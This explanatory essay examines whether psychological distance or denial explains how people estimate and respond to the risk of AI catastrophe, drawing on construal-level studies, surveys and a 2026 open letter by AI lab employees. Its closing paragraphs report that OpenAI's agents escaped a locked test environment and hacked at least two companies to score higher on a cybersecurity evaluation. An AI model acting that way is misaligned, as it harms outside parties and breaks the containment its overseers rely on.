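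About 180 people attended, but only 89 completed both surveys. Some who weren't persuaded may have left without answering the second one. There was no comparison audience, and after an hour of discussion about extinction, people may have felt they ought to give a higher number, even anonymously. The two authors were also the speaker and the moderator, and Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns about this danger.

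Even so, the event addressed likelihood, the dimension on which AI differs most from climate change. Soares argued that a catastrophe was likely, whereas Menon and Zhang only changed the date of a prediction. If disbelief is the main reason people do little about AI catastrophe, an hour of argument and questions suits the problem better than a message that makes catastrophe feel closer. But Kestin and Soares asked only about opinions, and only that evening, so their survey cannot show whether anyone who raised their estimate later acted on it.

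## What distance and denial imply for stated probabilities of AI catastrophe

If an AI catastrophe feels psychologically distant to someone, we would expect them to give it a low probability. Someone in implicatory denial may well give it a high probability, and the sign of their denial is that they do nothing about it. Neither account can show that a stated probability is wrong, and a low one may simply follow from the person's view of how AI will develop.

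### Why "it feels distant" partly repeats "it seems unlikely"

If people who feel that an AI catastrophe is remote also give it a low probability, the feeling does not necessarily explain the estimate. Hypotheticality, one of the four dimensions of psychological distance, is how unlikely or uncertain an event seems. Wakslak (2012), in *The where and when of likely and unlikely events*, reasons that the less likely an event is, the more hypothetical it is and the more distant it should seem. By that definition, anyone who gives a catastrophe a low probability already feels distant from it in one respect, so this kind of distance cannot explain the low probability.

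The explanation is not circular if distance in time, space or social relation lowers the stated probability. Wakslak tested whether people link likelihood to place and time. She told 28 students at a US East Coast university that 85% of household cats have one protein in their blood and 15% have another. The students then decided which protein belonged to a nearby friend's cat and which to the cat of a friend 3,000 miles away. Nothing in the story favoured either answer, but 71% assigned the rare protein to the distant cat. In a second study, 39 students tended to place a rare poker hand later in the evening than a common one.

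The students had almost nothing else to go on, and the instructions for the cat study said there were no right or wrong answers. Someone estimating the risk from AI can draw on arguments and news, so the association may matter much less.

When a question covers only a fixed period, as Hoes and Gilardi's did, people who expect powerful AI to arrive later can reasonably give a lower probability of catastrophe. To separate this from the effect of psychological distance, researchers would have to ask people when they expect powerful AI to arrive.

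Another way to avoid the circularity is to compare how remote an event feels to people who give it the same probability. *What are the Odds*, a master's thesis (Vrablicz, 2021), describes two experiments in which an event's probability stayed the same but people's feelings about it differed. Windschitl and Weber told people that there was a 5% chance of rain in either Madrid or London, and people felt that rain was more likely in London. Maglio and Polman found that an event with a 30% chance felt closer when the estimate had risen from 20% than when it had fallen from 40%. If that applies to AI, two people who both put the probability of catastrophe at 10% could feel quite differently about the danger, depending on whether their estimates had risen or fallen. But Vrablicz notes that nobody had yet replicated Maglio and Polman's result.

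### Whether abstract thinking lowers the number

Construal level theory also predicts, without circularity, that thinking abstractly makes events seem less likely. Wakslak and Trope (2008), in *The Effect of Construal Level on Subjective Probability Estimates*, led people to think abstractly or concretely and then asked them to judge probabilities, such as the chance that a man looking through his mail would find a credit-card offer. People thinking abstractly gave lower estimates, even when the exercise that prompted this thinking had nothing to do with the events. The proposed reason is that people usually think about unlikely things abstractly, so they come to treat abstractness as a sign that something is unlikely. If so, someone who thinks of AI catastrophe only as "loss of control" should give it a lower probability than someone who pictures how it might happen.

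Lermer, Streicher and colleagues (2016), in *Thinking Concretely Increases the Perceived Likelihood of Risks*, tested the idea on risks of death. For each of 30 things, the abstract group named a broader category, such as "plant" for "flower", and the concrete group named a narrower one, such as "rose". A third group skipped the exercise. Everyone then estimated the chance of dying within a year from various causes, on a scale from 1 in 1 to 1 in 100 million. The researchers averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts those averages back into odds.

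| Study | Participants | Abstract exercise | No exercise | Concrete exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk to a person in Germany | 93 students and alumni | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 15,500 | 1 in 3,500 |
| Risk to oneself | 115 students and alumni | 1 in 83,000 | 1 in 35,500 | 1 in 16,600 |

In both studies, the concrete group's estimates were about five times as high as the abstract group's. The answers varied more in the second study, where the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. In the first study, the abstract group's estimates were almost the same as those of the group that did no exercise, so nearly all of the gap came from concrete thinking raising the estimates.

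The effect did not appear in a third study, of 85 risk managers at a reinsurance company. Managers gave higher estimates after either exercise than after none, and their estimates did not differ between the two exercises. Lermer and colleagues suggest that the odd task puzzled the managers and made them think more carefully, or that their expertise made them less susceptible. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

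The answers also suggest that such numbers can be a poor guide to what people know. In the first study, the abstract group estimated the yearly risk of dying from any cause at about 1 in 12,000, lower than its estimate for heart attacks alone (about 1 in 2,300). The true risk of dying from any cause was 1 in 96. If people are this inconsistent about ordinary causes of death, we may learn little about what they believe from a single number for AI catastrophe.

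Concrete thinking did not always make people more accurate. In the first study, all three groups overestimated the rarest causes of death, and the abstract group's estimates were closest to the official statistics. The concrete group did better on common causes, which people mostly underestimated. Whether concrete thinking would improve someone's estimate of AI catastrophe therefore depends on how likely the catastrophe is, which is what people disagree about.

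These studies were small and changed the original task, so they do not directly repeat Wakslak and Trope's experiments. Researchers have more often tested the reverse effect, that people think more abstractly about unlikely events, and it has replicated poorly. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020), in *Subjective Likelihood and the Construal Level of Future Events*, failed twice to replicate it and then examined the seven significant results published earlier. Five only narrowly passed the usual test of significance, which suggests selective reporting. Calderon and colleagues advised against treating likelihood as a psychological distance until there was better evidence. Vrablicz also failed to replicate another of the original experiments, and the later international project by Calderon and colleagues found no clear effect.

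Abstract thinking could lower probability estimates even if unlikely events do not make people think abstractly. But the failed replications weaken the proposed explanation for this effect, which is that people come to treat abstractness as a sign of unlikelihood because they think about unlikely events more abstractly.

A simpler explanation is that details make an event easier to imagine. Vrablicz describes a 1985 experiment by Sherman and colleagues in which people read about the symptoms of a disease. Those who read about specific symptoms, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, rated their chance of catching it higher than did those who read about vague ones, such as a malfunctioning nervous system. A detailed story about an AI takeover might raise people's probability estimates in the same way. That would not make the estimates more accurate, because a story with ten specific steps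 is less likely to come true than the general outcome it illustrates.

### How sceptics can arrive at a low number

A low probability can also come from an argument. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that AI far more capable than people will arrive within 30 years, a 20% chance that it would then pursue harmful goals, and a 20% chance that people would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 2%. A more worried person who says 80%, 50% and 50% gets 20%. Their answers differ tenfold, although neither takes an extreme view of any step.

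Sceptics can also give reasons for their estimates. One that Kestin and Soares mention from their Harvard event is that language models learn from human data and so may interpret human goals better than earlier kinds of AI. Anyone who finds this convincing should think harmful goals less likely. A critic can reply that understanding human goals is different from sharing them, and that the three steps leave out other routes to disaster. This disagreement is about AI, so measuring how remote a catastrophe feels to the sceptic would not settle it.

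The psychological explanations apply to high estimates too. If thinking in vague terms lowers people's estimates, vivid stories may inflate them. A better sign of bias in either direction would be an estimate that changes with the wording of the question or the vividness of a story, but not with relevant evidence.

### What denial predicts

Cohen's three kinds of denial affect stated probabilities of catastrophe differently. Literal denial lowers them, because someone who insists that AI cannot become dangerous will put the probability near zero. Interpretive denial may lower them too, depending on the question. A person might expect AI systems to run the world one day but call this progress, and so give a high probability of AI taking control and a low probability of catastrophe.

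Implicatory denial does not change a person's stated probability of AI catastrophe, because the person still accepts the facts. A survey that collects only probabilities therefore cannot detect it. Researchers would also need to know what each person does about the risk.

Norgaard claims that denial is social. If norms keep AI catastrophe out of conversation, people should give higher probabilities in an anonymous survey than they would admit to colleagues, or rarely mention the subject at work.

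| Number | Conduct | Distance account | Denial account | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Changed | The threat feels near | No denial | The person sees something useful to do |
| High | Unchanged | The threat seems likely but feels far off in time, space or social relation | Implicatory denial | The person can do nothing useful |
| Low | Unchanged | The threat feels distant | Literal or interpretive denial, if the person has good reason to know better | The person finds the case for danger weak |
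| Low | Changed | Does not predict this | No denial | Even a small chance of such a large loss seems worth reducing |

People who give a low probability of catastrophe and carry on as before fit every explanation, so they provide little evidence for any of them. People who give a high probability and carry on are more like the residents of Bygdaby, but they may also carry on because there is nothing useful they can do. A person who says 2% and changes career to work on AI safety shows that a low probability need not lead to inaction. Whether a probability is low also depends on the outcome, because 5% is low for an ordinary forecast but not for the chance that everyone will die.

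### What a 10% chance over 30 years asks of someone

A stated 10% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next 30 years works out to about 0.35% a year if the risk is the same every year. The chance of getting through all 30 years is 90%, so the yearly probability p satisfies (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.9, which gives p = 1 − 0.9^(1/30) ≈ 0.0035.

This figure is slightly higher than the average German's chance of dying of cancer in 2011, which was 0.28% according to the statistics Lermer and colleagues used. It can still seem negligible, since it leaves a 99.65% chance of getting through any given year. Lermer and colleagues also cite an experiment by Chandran and Menon in which risks seemed more likely and more threatening when described by the day than by the year, so the choice of period may affect how people react.

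The constant rate is a simplification. If the whole 10% fell within a single decade, the risk would be about 1% a year in that decade and zero in the other two.

This person has little reason to change most of their private plans. They think there is a 90% chance that no such catastrophe will happen, so it makes sense to keep paying into a pension, and moving house would not protect them from extinction. Carrying on with ordinary life is therefore weak evidence of denial.

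It is harder to say whether they should try to reduce the risk. Suppose that by campaigning they could lower the probability of extinction by one in a billion. Their own chance of survival would hardly change, but with about 8 billion people alive, the expected benefit would be eight lives, which is well worth a few evenings' work. However, the one-in-a-billion figure is invented, and someone who does not know which policies would help cannot be sure that campaigning would lower the risk at all, since a rule that slowed down careful developers might help careless ones.

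As with climate change, it is fair to accuse someone of denial only if they know of something useful they could do. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, agrees that a particular safety law would reduce the risk, and changes the subject when a friend asks them to sign a petition for it. Implicatory denial is then a plausible explanation, although they may just dislike petitions.

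### The numbers AI researchers give

People who build AI have more influence over the risk, so their conduct is more revealing. Kestin and Soares adapted their question about extinction or a permanent loss of power from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The 1,321 researchers who answered the original question gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

If half of the AI researchers surveyed said 5% or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%, so quoting only the median hides a large disagreement. The question had no time limit, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly risk. The survey is also three years old and covered AI researchers in general, which makes it a poor guide to what staff at the leading companies think now.

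Kestin and Soares point out that career choice may lower researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe, while understanding the technical problems may raise them. People who think AI is extremely dangerous may decide not to work on it, so a low average among those who do would not prove self-deception. Following the same people over time would help distinguish the two explanations. If career choice explains the low estimates, they should already be low before people join an AI company, but if people play down the danger to justify their work, their estimates should fall after they join.

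The survey also does not show how researchers deal with the risk they report. Someone who says 20% might work on safety, avoid thinking about the subject, or keep building AI because they expect others to build it anyway. Telling these responses apart would require long interviews and observing people at work, as in Norgaard's study.

### AI salaries and Norwegian oil

Norgaard claims that silence protects Norway's oil income. Silence could likewise protect the income of AI company employees, who earn their living from the technology that might cause the catastrophe. Norwegian officials justified their country's oil production by calling other countries' production dirtier, and an AI company can similarly say that it has to stay ahead because its rivals would be less careful. Both arguments are convenient for the people who make them, but they may still be true.

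The comparison is weaker in other ways. Residents of Bygdaby had almost no control over oil production, whereas AI companies cannot train new models without their researchers. Industry leaders have also talked about extinction in public. Kestin and Soares note that in 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

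On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies building the most advanced models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports more than 1,200 by the next day. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes the letter's request that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate one.

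The letter counts against the idea that people whose income depends on AI keep quiet about its dangers, as residents of Bygdaby did about climate change. But signing was probably fairly safe, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* also reproduces a statement from OpenAI supporting the letter's aim. Students in the climate experiments were more willing to talk when the people around them seemed to agree, and AI employees may likewise speak more freely when their bosses do. We also can't tell from the number of signatures how many colleagues chose not to sign, or why.

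The signatories could go on building the same models after signing a letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests a reason that does not involve denial. In a prisoner's dilemma, all the companies might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slowed down alone would lose ground to its rivals. A company could therefore take the danger seriously and still keep building while it asks governments to coordinate a slowdown. The dilemma explains the companies' behaviour better than that of individual employees, who could resign, although they may expect their employers to replace them.

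A security breach a week before the letter appears to have changed what OpenAI did. On 21 July, the company revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its model training.

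This fits the distance account, since the danger had become concrete and close. But the breach was also new evidence of what the agents could do, and a company whose systems have just broken into other businesses has legal and commercial reasons to stop and fix the problem. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to find out whether the breach raised people's estimates of the danger or only made the same estimates harder to ignore.
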